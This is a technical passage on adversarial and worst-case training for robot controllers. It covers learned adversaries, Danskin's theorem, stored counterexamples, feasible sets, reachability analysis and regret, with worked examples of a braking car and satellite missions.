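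Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition controller in simulation, with a 5% chance that the learned adversary would replace the random disturbances. A new adversary could not topple the robot under the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The robot also stayed upright in a real-world test in which an operator pushed it as well. Retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains, so the extra robustness barely affected normal walking.

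The second attack's failure is encouraging, but it means only that another search found no counterexample. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a controller without sideways pushes, and the first adversary toppled it by pushing it towards one side. Retraining fixed that weakness, but a second adversary toppled the retrained controller by pushing it towards the other side.

### Tuning the adversary

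A learned adversary has its own training settings, such as the learning rate, and poor settings produce a weak adversary that makes any controller look safe. Andam and colleagues measured how much these settings matter. Their adversaries perturb observations, so the controller receives a slightly false state while the physics stays the same. They score the controller by its return, the total reward of a run, so their results measure task performance rather than a safety margin.

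They trained controllers with six defences, which are training methods meant to make a controller robust, and attacked each with the same 432 adversary settings. The strongest 5% of settings, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences. An evaluator who tunes an adversary against one controller and reuses its settings on another may therefore badly overestimate the second controller's robustness.

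They also compared a grid search over settings with random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. The larger random searches came closer to the strongest attacks from the grid, but none found a stronger one. We would expect roughly this, because if 5% of settings produce a strong adversary, a random search of 7 settings has a 30% chance of including at least one, and a search of 56 has a 94% chance.

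The type of adversary can matter even more than its settings. One controller for a simulated two-legged walker had a return of 5,781 without attack. The strongest of 600 adversaries of one type reduced this to 4,701, a loss of 19%, and the controller would have seemed robust if testing had stopped there. The strongest of 432 adversaries of another type reduced the return to 1,624, a loss of 72%.

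Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average return over the worst few per cent of adversaries, because an average over all adversaries can hide a disastrous failure. But thorough testing requires a lot of compute. Evaluating the six defences took about 8,300 CPU-hours per simulated robot.

### Learned adversary or gradient search

The main advantage of a learned adversary is that one network works for many initial states, while a gradient search over disturbance sequences has to start again for each of them. If the search takes 10 restarts of 50 rollouts, it uses 500 rollouts per initial state. Andam and colleagues trained many of their adversaries for 2 million simulator steps, or 10,000 rollouts of 200 steps. Training one such adversary therefore takes as many rollouts as searching from 20 initial states, or from 8,640 if we first have to try 432 settings.

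A learned adversary also needs no derivatives from the simulator, so it can attack a walking robot even though repeated foot contact makes those derivatives unreliable. During controller training, the adversary can continue from its current parameters after each controller update instead of starting over.

Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Wang, Hu and colleagues point out in *MAGICS* that alternating updates, including those in ISAACS, may fail to converge or get stuck at a poor solution. In their method, the disturbance policy learns faster than the controller by a set factor, and the critic's update accounts for how both policies will respond to it. They prove that this converges locally to a solution where neither policy can do better with a small change, though a very different disturbance could still be much worse for the controller.

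A learned adversary is usually also a weaker optimiser for any single run, because one network has to serve every initial state. Direct search can optimise for that one run and use the exact safety margin. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore replaces the second learning agent with a falsification search guided by a temporal logic formula, so there are fewer reward functions to tune and fewer adversary parameters to optimise.

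If the simulator is differentiable, the two approaches combine easily. The learned adversary runs from an initial state, and its recorded pushes become the starting point for gradient ascent over the whole sequence. In a simulation without randomness, replaying those pushes reproduces the adversary's run exactly, so a search that keeps the best sequence it has seen can't do worse than the adversary. Any improvement means the adversary fell short of the worst case by at least that much.

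## Training the controller on the worst cases found

Once a search has found the worst initial state $x^*$, the training program must compute which way to move the controller's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the worst-case loss $W(\theta)$. Changing $\theta$ changes the loss of the run from $x^*$, and it may also make a slightly different initial state the worst one.

### The gradient of a maximum

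Danskin's theorem, from 1967, lets us ignore the second effect. If $x^*$ is the only initial state with the highest loss, then

$$\nabla W(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*)$$

where the right-hand side treats $x^*$ as a constant.

The full derivative has another term by the chain rule, the slope of the loss in $x_0$ multiplied by the change in $x^*$ as the controller's parameters change. If $x^*$ lies inside $X_0$, that slope is zero because $x^*$ is a maximum. If $x^*$ lies on the edge, the loss may still increase in directions that leave $X_0$, but $x^*$ can only move along the edge, where the slope is zero.

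We can check this with the loss $L = \theta x - x^2/2$. The worst $x$ is $\theta$, so $W = \theta^2/2$. At $\theta = 3$, the worst case is $x = 3$ and $W = 4.5$. Raising $\theta$ to 3.1 raises $W$ to 4.805, while the loss at the old worst case, $x = 3$, rises to 4.8. The difference of 0.005 shrinks with the square of the step, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

The theorem requires $X_0$ to be closed and bounded, as it is when each coordinate ranges between a fixed minimum and maximum. It also requires the gradient in $\theta$ to exist and be continuous in both $\theta$ and $x_0$. ReLU units, a common building block of neural networks, violate this condition because they have a kink at zero. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, argues that this doesn't matter in practice because training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

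Jumps are a more serious problem. For the car that checks its distance only every quarter of a second, the derivative in $k$ with $x^*$ fixed is 0, but at $k = 18$ the worst-case loss falls by 1 m for every metre we add to $k$. The worst case is at a jump and moves with it, so the whole effect comes from the movement of $x^*$.

Where the theorem holds, it saves a lot of computation. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) describes the resulting method, which treats the worst case as a stand-alone vector and ignores its dependence on the parameters. Suppose a search takes 50 gradient steps, each with a rollout of 200 time steps. Differentiating through the search would mean differentiating through 10,000 simulation steps, and it would require second derivatives of the dynamics because every search step already uses a gradient. With the theorem, computing the parameter gradient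 takes only one rollout from $x^*$ and one backward pass. The search doesn't have to be differentiable, so it could use Bayesian optimisation instead.

For the original braking car with $k = 18$, the search ended at (30, 15) with a loss of 4.5 m. This worst case isn't unique, because a car that starts at 15 m/s overshoots by 4.5 m from any distance in $X_0$. But the derivative in $k$ is −1 for all of these states, so the formula still gives the right gradient. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises $k$ by 1 m per step and reaches 23 m after five steps. The margin at (30, 15) is then

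$$23 - \frac{15^2}{10} = +0.5 \text{ m}$$

A new search from (30, 10) climbs to 15 m/s again and ends at this margin of +0.5 m, so it finds no violation.

### Ties and local peaks

When several initial states tie for the highest loss, their gradients may point in different directions. If the parameters move in the direction $h$, the rate of change of $W$ is

$$W'(\theta; h) = \max_{x \in X^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x)$$

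where $X^*(\theta)$ is the set of tied worst cases. To lower $W$, a step has to lower the loss at all of them.

Suppose initial states A and B both have a loss of 2, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) in two parameters. A gradient step on A alone, with a step size of 0.1, changes the parameters by (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers the loss at A by 0.5 but raises it at B by 0.3, so the worst-case loss $W$ rises from 2 to 2.3. A smaller step would still raise $W$, but by less. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step against it with the same step size lowers both losses by 0.1.

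Madry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. They proved that $W$ rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. But where maximisers tie, $W$ can rise in both directions, as $|x|$ does at zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the corollary and a corrected method in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that their method combines a finite set of worst cases to approximate the steepest descent direction. For convex losses, the generalised gradients at a tie are all the weighted averages of the tied gradients (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019). The shortest of these gives the steepest descent,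 and in the example it is (1, 0).

Worst-case training tends to produce near-ties, because it lowers the highest peak in the loss until a second peak is equally high, and then has to lower both. In tests on image classifiers, the corrected direction gave faster progress early in training and was more stable. But the simple method often works well too. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network, Latorre and colleagues report that training on a single worst case performed better, and that current theory can't explain why.

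A search can also end at a local peak that is lower than the global maximum. Madry and colleagues handle this case by applying the theorem to a smaller set around the peak, where the local maximum is the global one. A gradient step then lowers the worst-case loss over that smaller set, but this loss is only a lower bound on $W$. If a search finds a peak of +3 m and misses one of +8 m, training may lower the first to −1 m while the second stays at +8 m or rises.

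*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training still converges when the search stops slightly short of the maximum. The proof doesn't cover a search that ends up at a local maximum other than the global one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search is inexact, but reports that training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

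Madry and colleagues trained an image classifier against an attack that takes a single gradient step. It classified 95.1% of the test images correctly under that attack, but 0.0% under an attack that takes seven steps.

### Storing the cases

Training only on the latest worst case can undo earlier progress. Suppose a car passes a post on its left when it starts from A and a post on its right when it starts from B. The controller steers it $\theta$ metres to the right, where $\theta$ is between −3 and 3. The margin is $1 + \theta$ from A and $1 - \theta$ from B.

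With $\theta = 3$, the car hits the post when it starts from B, with a loss of 2. The best response to B alone is $\theta = -3$, but then the car hits the post when it starts from A, also with a loss of 2. The best response to A alone is $\theta = 3$, so the program alternates between the two values forever. Yet with $\theta = 0$, the car avoids the post from both starting points with a metre to spare. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses may fail to converge even for a simple linear classifier, although a robust solution exists.

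Dawson and Fan therefore keep every worst case they find. These are the ten lines of their algorithm, with the settings from their experiments:

1. Draw 8 initial states at random from $X_0$ and store them.
2. Leave the record of the previous worst case empty.
3. Start a new round, up to a maximum of 10.
4. Find the parameters that minimise the mean loss over the stored states.
5. Hold these parameters fixed and search for the initial state with the highest loss.
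6. Compare this state with the previous worst case.
7. If the two are the same, stop.
8. Otherwise, record the new state as the previous worst case.
9. Add it to the stored states and go back to line 3.
10. Return the parameters and the stored states.

Lines 4 and 5 use gradients from a differentiable simulator. The random states in line 1 keep the optimiser from fitting the parameters to a single bad case, and the states found by search cover failures that a small random sample would miss.

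The algorithm never checks whether the loss is negative, so it can stop while the controller still fails from the last state the search found. If it runs out of rounds, it adds the last worst case to the store without retraining the controller on it. A user would therefore need to check the sign of the final loss before accepting the controller.

### Who moves first

Dawson and Fan state that the designer has to commit to $\theta$ before the adversary chooses, but they print the problem as a maximum over the adversary's choices of a minimum over $\theta$. Read literally, this lets the designer pick a different controller for each initial state. It can make a system look much safer than it is, since for any loss

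$$\max_{x_0} \min_\theta L(\theta, x_0) \le \min_\theta \max_{x_0} L(\theta, x_0)$$

In the two-post example, a designer who knows the initial state can steer 3 m away from the post and achieve a loss of −4 in either case, so the left side is −4. A single controller for both initial states can do no better than −1, at $\theta = 0$, which makes the right side −1. The right side matches the order of lines 4 and 5 in the algorithm.

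The algorithm's stated goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The example has no such pair. At $\theta = 0$, the designer could do better against A by steering right and against B by steering left. The example does have a min-max solution, so that is the safer goal to state.

### Two satellite missions

Dawson and Fan tested their algorithm on the satellite that must approach a target in low Earth orbit. The satellite starts 10 to 13 m away along each of two axes and up to 3 m off along the third, and its initial velocity can be up to 1 m/s in either direction along each axis. The parameters are the waypoints of a path and the gains of a feedback controller that follows it. Each training run therefore produces a plan for one mission that has to work from any initial position and velocity in this six-dimensional box.

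In the first mission, the satellite must come within 0.1 m of the target, but it must stay at least 2 m away until it has slowed to 0.1 m/s, and it must not exceed that speed for the rest of the run. The second mission also requires it to spend at least 10 seconds between 2 and 3 m from the target. The strongest competing method was domain randomisation, which minimised the mean loss over 64 random initial states without any search. Each method made 50 plans per mission from different random seeds, and a plan failed if its margin was negative under the worst initial state found for it.

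| Method | Failed plans, mission 1 | Mean time, mission 1 | Failed plans, mission 2 | Mean time, mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored counterexamples | 3 of 50 | 53.7 s | 4 of 50 | 194.2 s |
| 64 random states | 14 of 50 | 114.3 s | 17 of 50 | more than twice as long |

A third method, mixed-integer optimisation, can find the best plan in principle, but it couldn't solve even one instance to optimality within an hour.

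In the first mission, the new algorithm added one to four counterexamples (median two) to its 8 random states. It therefore optimised over about 10 states instead of 64, which explains much of the time saved. The differences in failures, 3 against 14 and 4 against 17, are unlikely to be due to chance. The failure rate is less certain, because 3 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

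However, the comparison probably favours the new algorithm. Dawson and Fan describe no test adversary separate from the one in line 5. If the same local search scored the plans, training had already adjusted the new algorithm's plans until that search returned nothing new, while the other plans had not been trained against it. A different search might find failures in some of the 47 plans that passed, or in some of the 36 randomised ones.

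### What to minimise over the stored cases

Line 4 minimises the mean loss, which can fail for the same reason as the mean over all of $X_0$. With the two posts, the mean loss over A and B is −1 for every value of $\theta$, so $\theta = 3$ looks as good as $\theta = 0$, even though the car crashes from B when $\theta = 3$.

The main alternatives are the maximum over the stored cases and the average over the worst fraction, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. A fourth option is the mean of the flat penalty introduced earlier, $\max(0, m - \rho)$, where $m$ is the required margin. Suppose the store contains nine safe cases, each with a loss of −5 metres, and one crash with a loss of +10 metres. An update would lower the crash's loss to +7 metres and raise each safe case's loss to −4.6 metres.

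| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.5 | −3.44 |
| Maximum | 10 | 7 |
| Average of the worst two | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Mean penalty with $m$ = 1 m | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The mean gets slightly worse, so an optimiser that minimises it would reject the update. The other three objectives improve.

The maximum matches the goal of worst-case training most closely, but its gradient comes from one case at a time, so training can jump between cases with similar losses. A single false alarm among the stored cases can also determine the whole gradient. Averaging over the worst fraction of cases is steadier, but the designer has to choose the fraction. The mean penalty is often the most practical choice, because training can still improve task performance once every stored case has the required margin. If the controller can't satisfy all the cases at once, though, training on the mean penalty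 may leave one bad crash in place because doing so allows small improvements elsewhere.

None of these objectives makes up for cases that are missing from the store, and a small store can be misleading even when its maximum is well below zero.

### The cost in ordinary performance

The car that starts from (30, 10) stops 8 m from the wall with $k = 18$ and 13 m from it with $k = 23$. If its task is to park close to the wall, training on the 15 m/s case has made this ordinary run 5 m worse.

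Most of this disadvantage arises because the controller is simple and brakes at the same distance whatever its speed. A controller that brakes at $v^2/10 + 0.5$ metres from the wall would have the same 0.5 m margin at (30, 15) and would also stop 0.5 m from the wall when started from (30, 10).

Using a larger neural network can also reduce the ordinary performance lost to adversarial training. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered a small image classifier's accuracy on unmodified images from 92.7% to 79.4%. A wider network lost less, dropping from 95.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. These are old results on images, so the exact numbers don't carry over to controllers. The four-legged robot ANYmal followed speed commands almost as well after adversarial retraining as before, so the loss for a controller can be very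 small.

How much performance is lost on ordinary initial states depends on both the controller and the adversary's limits. A car that has to allow for very weak brakes drives cautiously on every trip, even though its brakes work on the vast majority of them. It therefore makes sense to choose realistic limits before the search starts and to measure performance on ordinary initial states after every few rounds of training.

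### Correcting the failing runs

The training program can also use a failing run without computing the gradient of its safety loss in $\theta$. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, use model-predictive control (MPC) to compute better actions for the states in the run, then train the network to imitate them. MPC plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first action and then plans again. This is slow, while a small neural network returns an action almost instantly.

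Their vehicles have to follow a path without straying too far to the side. Training works as follows:

1. Compute the MPC action for a set of states, 200 for a car or 100 for a quadrotor drone, and train a network to reproduce these actions.
2. Search for initial states from which the network fails, using gradients and random restarts.
3. Compute the MPC action for states along the failing runs, and keep the states where it differs clearly from the network's action.
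4. Add 100 of these for the car, or 50 for the drone, to all the earlier data, retrain the network and return to step 2.

Clavière and colleagues warn that a network trained only on the new failures would probably overfit to them and lose its correct behaviour elsewhere, so they keep all the earlier data. The process succeeds when the search finds no failures within its budget, and they stop it after 25 rounds if it hasn't succeeded.

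Training succeeded for 20 of 25 networks for the car and 24 of 25 for the drone, and only 4 of those 44 networks needed more than five rounds. Network size seems to explain the five failures with the car, since all five networks had only three or four neurons in their first layer, and all 16 networks with five or more succeeded. The one failure with the drone was on a path with a bend about twice as sharp as any other.

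How well this training works depends heavily on the search. For ten intermediate drone networks, gradient search found between 7 and 47 failures each, while the same number of random runs found none. If training had stopped when random tests found no failures, it could have ended with any of these ten unsafe networks. But for one of the 13 car networks, gradient search found no failures, while random sampling found two and a grid found one. A batch of random tests before accepting a controller takes little time and would have caught that case.

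The method is also limited by the MPC that the network imitates, which ignores disturbances and does not guarantee that the vehicle stays within bounds. The MPC's cost function covers only distance from the path and control effort. If the MPC also fails from some initial state, the network learns to copy that failure. The training loss weights action errors the same wherever they occur, although a small steering error beside an obstacle can matter more than a large one on an open road.

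### Retraining what the robot sees

Sometimes the controller is sound but the perception model that feeds it makes errors. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) keeps an MPC controller fixed and retrains the neural network that turns camera images into waypoints for it. The adversary looks for images that raise the control cost, whereas an ordinary attack on an image network looks for any large error, including errors that barely affect the robot's motion.

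To do this, they differentiate through the whole chain. An image generator draws a scene from a short list of numbers, the network turns the image into waypoints, and the MPC follows the waypoints at some cost $J$. The MPC is the solution of a convex optimisation problem, and standard software can differentiate that solution with respect to the waypoints. The chain rule then gives the gradient of $J$ with respect to the numbers that describe the scene. The adversary changes those numbers from $\nu$ to $\bar\nu$ to maximise

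$$J(\bar\nu) - \kappa \|\bar\nu - \nu\|^2$$

The second term keeps the new scene close to the original, and the designer chooses the weight $\kappa$. In a task where a plane taxis along a runway, the adversary learned to blur the centre line, as fog would. The program adds the worst version it found of each scene to the original data and retrains the network once.

They compared this with standard data augmentation, which randomly changes the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the training images. On scenes unlike those in the training data, their method lowered the average control cost by 33.6% in a simple planning task, 29.1% for a robot arm and 36.2% for the plane. On adversarial scenes the reductions were 49.9%, 36.2% and 41.7%, but those test scenes were generated by the same algorithm the method uses for training. On ordinary scenes, the retrained network was about as good as the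 original and slightly worse than networks trained with standard augmentation or more ordinary data.

The plane's unfamiliar test images showed the runway at night. The waypoint network had not trained on night images, but the image generator had, so the adversary could produce night-like scenes. This is a realistic use of a good renderer, but it is weak evidence that the method can anticipate conditions missing from all the data. The results are also averages over test images, not worst cases.

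### A training set that changes with the controller

Dawson and Fan's store only grows, so it can fill up with cases that the controller solved long ago. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two sets of fixed size, one of random initial states and one of the hardest states found so far. Early in training, the program moves the hardest few per cent of each batch into the second set and draws new random states to replace them. The second set keeps changing as harder states appear or the controller improves on the old ones.

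Each later batch takes a fixed share from the hard set and the rest from the random set. Within the hard set, a state with difficulty score $z_i$ has a weight of

$$e^{\alpha z_i}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every hard state is equally likely to enter the batch, and training minimises something like a mean. With a large $\alpha$, the hardest states dominate, much as they do in a smooth maximum. Varying $\alpha$ therefore covers most of the range between the mean and the maximum.

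The training loss has two parts. The first protects ordinary performance by penalising differences from an anchor controller, an earlier version of the controller that already drives well. The second is a safety loss, which comes from a verifier instead of a search. For each initial state, the verifier computes bounds on how far the vehicle could drift from the centre of its lane, whatever image the camera returns. A generator produces the images and can vary features such as lighting and road texture. The number of time steps that the bounds cover grows in stages, which makes training more stable.

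Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulated plane that taxis along a runway, a simulated car and a real car at one-tenth scale. In ordinary driving from 100 random initial states, the new controllers generally performed about as well as controllers trained with reinforcement learning. The verifier also checked each controller from 2,000 random initial states, and for all three vehicles the new controllers had considerably stronger guarantees than controllers from the competing methods.

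The guarantee covers the worst image but not the worst initial state. If the verifier proves safety from $V$ of $N$ random initial states, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ the safe share of all initial states is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N} \log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

With 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.03, so even if every state passes, the bound guarantees safety from only about 97% of initial states. The exact calculation for random tests with no failures gives about 99.85%. Both figures assume that the generator can closely match any image the real camera might produce, but the generator in these experiments drew greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

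## Initial states from which no controller is safe

With $k = 23$, the braking car passed a search that started 30 m from the wall. Suppose we restart the search at (21, 15), 21 m from the wall at 15 m/s. The car is already closer than 23 m, so it brakes at once, but it needs 1.5 m more than it has to stop. Starting closer makes the crash worse, so the search moves to (20, 15), on the edge of $X_0$, where the margin is −2.5 m.

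Training can't prevent this crash. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 22.5 m, and the car has only 20 m. The controller brakes from the first moment, so a small change to $k$ doesn't change the run, and the gradient with respect to $k$ is zero.

The crash also hides the differences between controllers. For every $k$ of 20 m or more, the worst-case loss is 2.5 m:

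| $k$ (m) | Margin from (20, 15) | Margin from (30, 15) | Share of $X_0$ that leads to a crash | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 8.6% | 2.5 |
| 21 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| 23 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5 |

Raising $k$ from 20 to 23 m removes about 94% of the crashes but doesn't change the worst-case loss. A perfect search would have trained a worse controller here, because once $k$ passed 20 m, the search would have returned (20, 15) every time, and training would have stopped with the car still crashing from (30, 15). Training reached 23 m only because every search stayed 30 m from the wall.

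In other tasks, the controller learns harmful behaviour from unsolvable cases. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a small grid world in which an agent looks for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step without reaching the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it touches the lava, it loses 15 points and the run ends. The adversary chose the goal's location and learned to put it in the lava. The agent then learned to jump into the lava immediately, because it lost fewer points that way than by searching for 20 steps without reaching the goal. Domain randomisation had the same result, because most of the random goals were in the lava too.

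### The feasible set

An initial state is feasible if at least one controller can keep the system safe from it. Let $V(x_0)$ be the safety margin that the best controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance, as in the safety game that ISAACS approximates. The feasible set is

$$F = \{x_0 \in X_0 : V(x_0) > 0\}$$

For the car, the best controller brakes immediately, so $V = p_0 - v_0^2/10$. About 99.5% of $X_0$ is feasible. If we take the maximum over $F$ instead of $X_0$, the worst-case loss again differs between controllers, and any $k$ above 22.5 m is safe from every state in $F$. A real car can still end up 20 m from a wall at 15 m/s, and something other than this controller, such as a speed limit, has to prevent that.

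Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes $V$ backward from the end of the run. With no time left, the value of a state is its margin $g(x)$. The method then moves back one time step at a time, using the Isaacs equation to set each state's value to the smaller of its margin and the value of the next state.

Suppose the car starts at (20, 15) and each step lasts one second. With no time left, the value of this state is 20 m. With one second left, the best action is full braking, which leads to 7.5 m and 10 m/s, so the value is 7.5 m. With two seconds left, the value is 0 m, and with three it is −2.5 m. The car is then stationary, so further steps change nothing. Repeating this calculation for every state gives the feasible set and the best action in each state.

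The standard method stores $V$ on a grid. With $M$ points for each of $n$ state variables, the grid has $M^n$ points, and the program updates all of them at every time step. At 40 points per variable, a system with five variables needs about 100 million points, and a drone with twelve needs $1.7 \times 10^{19}$. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* reports the same growth for systems that also switch between modes. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) avoids this growth for systems that split into independent parts, by solving each part separately and combining the results exactly. Most robots don't split that way.

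A neural network can replace the grid. *DeepReach* (2020) trains one to return $V$ for any state and time, and penalises it wherever its output and derivatives violate the continuous-time version of the Isaacs equation. The training points are random, and the only true values needed are those at the end of the run, which are already known. Training needs them because a constant function would also satisfy the equation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the derivatives. For each control, it compares the predicted value of the next state at the control's upper and lower limits and trains a policy to imitate the better choice. The paper tests this on problems with up to 80 dimensions.

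These networks scale well but lose the grid's main advantage, a dependable boundary between feasible and infeasible states. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which the network's feasible region was larger than the true one. In the same paper, checking even a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours. Estimates can also get worse as the controller improves, because a safer controller produces fewer violations to learn from (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*).

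If the network classifies an infeasible state as feasible, that one state can again determine the worst-case loss. If it classifies a feasible state as infeasible, training leaves out a crash that a better controller would avoid.

### Feasibility-guided exploration

Feasibility-guided exploration (FGE) learns the feasible set and the controller together. It comes from So and colleagues, whose snowstorm example showed how an average can give little weight to hard conditions. FGE works with initial conditions, which can include the weather or the position of an obstacle as well as the initial state.

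If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that an initial condition is feasible, but a crash doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better controller might have avoided the crash. FGE therefore stores every initial condition from which a run has been safe. It trains a classifier on an equal mix of these stored conditions, all labelled safe, and conditions from the latest runs, labelled by their outcome.

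An infeasible condition never gets a safe label from either source, so an ideal classifier gives it a probability of zero. For a stored condition, the ideal output is

$$\frac{d + s r}{d + r}$$

where $s$ is the current controller's chance of staying safe, and $d$ and $r$ are how often the condition appears among the samples from the store and from the latest runs. Suppose the controller has forgotten how to handle the condition, so $s = 0$. If $d = r$, the output is 0.5, which just meets the threshold for "feasible". If the condition is twice as common in the latest runs, the output is 1/3, and the classifier wrongly labels it infeasible.

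This mistake does little damage, because FGE doesn't discard the conditions it labels infeasible. It starts most of its training runs from them:

- 88% of runs start from conditions that the classifier currently labels infeasible. This is the explore distribution.
- 10% start from the rehearsal buffer, a list of solvable conditions that the controller handled badly at some point in training.
- 2% start from the original distribution.

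FGE fills the rehearsal buffer using a second classifier, which predicts how likely the current controller is to succeed from each stored condition. In every round, FGE adds the condition with the lowest predicted chance of success. The buffer resembles Dawson and Fan's store of counterexamples, except that some earlier run has shown each entry to be solvable. The controller learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for a failure, so FGE needs no gradients from the simulator.

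In one test task, an agent falls through a map from a random starting position, which is easy with probability 90%, hard but solvable with probability 0.01%, and impossible with probability 9.99%. Once the classifier has learned that the easy positions are feasible, the explore distribution contains only hard and impossible ones. The hard positions then make up 0.1% of exploratory runs, up from 0.01% under the original distribution. The other 99.9% are wasted on impossible positions, because FGE never permanently excludes a condition.

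So and colleagues also tested FGE on a car in traffic on a circular track, a one-legged robot that must avoid falling through a gap, a robot balancing on a moving platform, an aircraft flying in formation and a lunar lander controlled from images. The eight competing methods included domain randomisation, a version of Pinto and colleagues' adversary that chooses only the initial condition, and several methods based on regret. FGE covered over 50% more of the challenging initial conditions than the best existing method. In the harder tasks, the other methods' gains over domain randomisation were 40% to 90% smaller than FGE's.

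The sampling explains much of the difference. On the one-legged robot, FGE eventually started a third of its runs near the gap and learned to recover there. A competing method sampled the gap less often and did not learn to recover. On the circular track, removing the explore distribution greatly reduced coverage, and removing rehearsal made the controller fail in some conditions that domain randomisation could handle.

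The reported safety rates, which are near 100% for FGE, overstate how well every method performs. So and colleagues had no exact feasible set, so they counted a condition as feasible only if at least one of the tested methods had made it safe. The rates therefore leave out any solvable condition on which every method failed. FGE also accounted for almost all the conditions that only one method solved, so its own results largely determined the set it was scored on. The rates are still useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure how much of the true feasible set remains unsolved.

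FGE also depends on deterministic dynamics. With random gusts, a run could be safe by luck, and FGE would then permanently label that condition feasible. The convergence proof by So and colleagues covers only an idealised version of the training game, and they acknowledge that neural networks don't meet its assumptions.

### Shrinking the allowed set by hand

The simplest remedy is to shrink $X_0$ by requiring the car to start at least 23 m from the wall, which leaves no infeasible states. But this removes 15% of $X_0$ to eliminate the 0.5% that is infeasible, and a car can easily stop from most of the removed states. Suppose a faulty controller waits one second before braking whenever it starts closer than 23 m. From (21, 12), the car would travel 12 m before braking, then need another 14.4 m to stop with only 9 m left. A search over the smaller set can't find this crash, even though braking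 at once would have stopped the car with 6.6 m to spare.

We could cut along the exact curve $p_0 = v_0^2/10$ instead, but only because we already know $V$ for the car. Lanier and colleagues argue that setting such limits by hand becomes impractical when the adversary controls many coefficients, layouts or events. We may also be tempted to shrink the set until the current controller passes.

### Subtracting the best achievable loss

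Regret is the difference between the controller's loss and the lowest loss that any controller could achieve from the same initial state:

$$R(\theta, x_0) = L(\theta, x_0) - \min_{\pi} L(\pi, x_0)$$

At (20, 15), the car with $k = 23$ does as well as possible, so its regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by returning there. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) note in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that choosing cases by regret avoids those that are too easy as well as those that are impossible.

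Maximising regret works poorly with a raw safety margin. With $k = 20$, the car's regret is $p_0 - 20$, because braking immediately would always have saved that much distance. From (40, 5), the regret is 20 m, although the car stops 17.5 m from the wall. From (21, 14.3), the regret is only 1 m, although the car hits the wall when it could have stopped in time. An adversary that maximises regret would therefore choose the harmless run over the avoidable crash.

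Using the flat penalty $\max(0, -\rho)$ as the loss fixes this. The regret falls to zero at (40, 5), is about 0.4 m at (21, 14.3), and remains zero at (20, 15). The maximum regret is 2.5 m for $k = 20$ and zero for $k = 23$, so it shows the improvement between the two controllers that the worst-case loss did not show.

But we rarely know the lowest achievable loss. PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent on the same cases. As So and colleagues point out, if both agents fail in a hard but solvable case, the estimated regret is zero. The case then looks impossible, and neither agent has an incentive to learn it. Another method, SFL, scores a case by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the controller's current success rate, so a case it never solves also scores zero.

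Even when regret is computed exactly, minimising its maximum can leave avoidable failures uncorrected if the controller lacks information. In an example by Beukman and colleagues, two T-shaped mazes look identical but have their goals on opposite sides. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and choosing the wrong side loses 1, so no agent can do better across both than guess, which leaves a regret of 1 in each. In a set of ordinary mazes, the regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore presents only the T-mazes, and an agent can keep performing badly in the ordinary ones without raising the maximum regret. To solve this, Beukman and colleagues fix the agent's behaviour in the highest-regret cases, minimise the maximum regret over the rest, and repeat.

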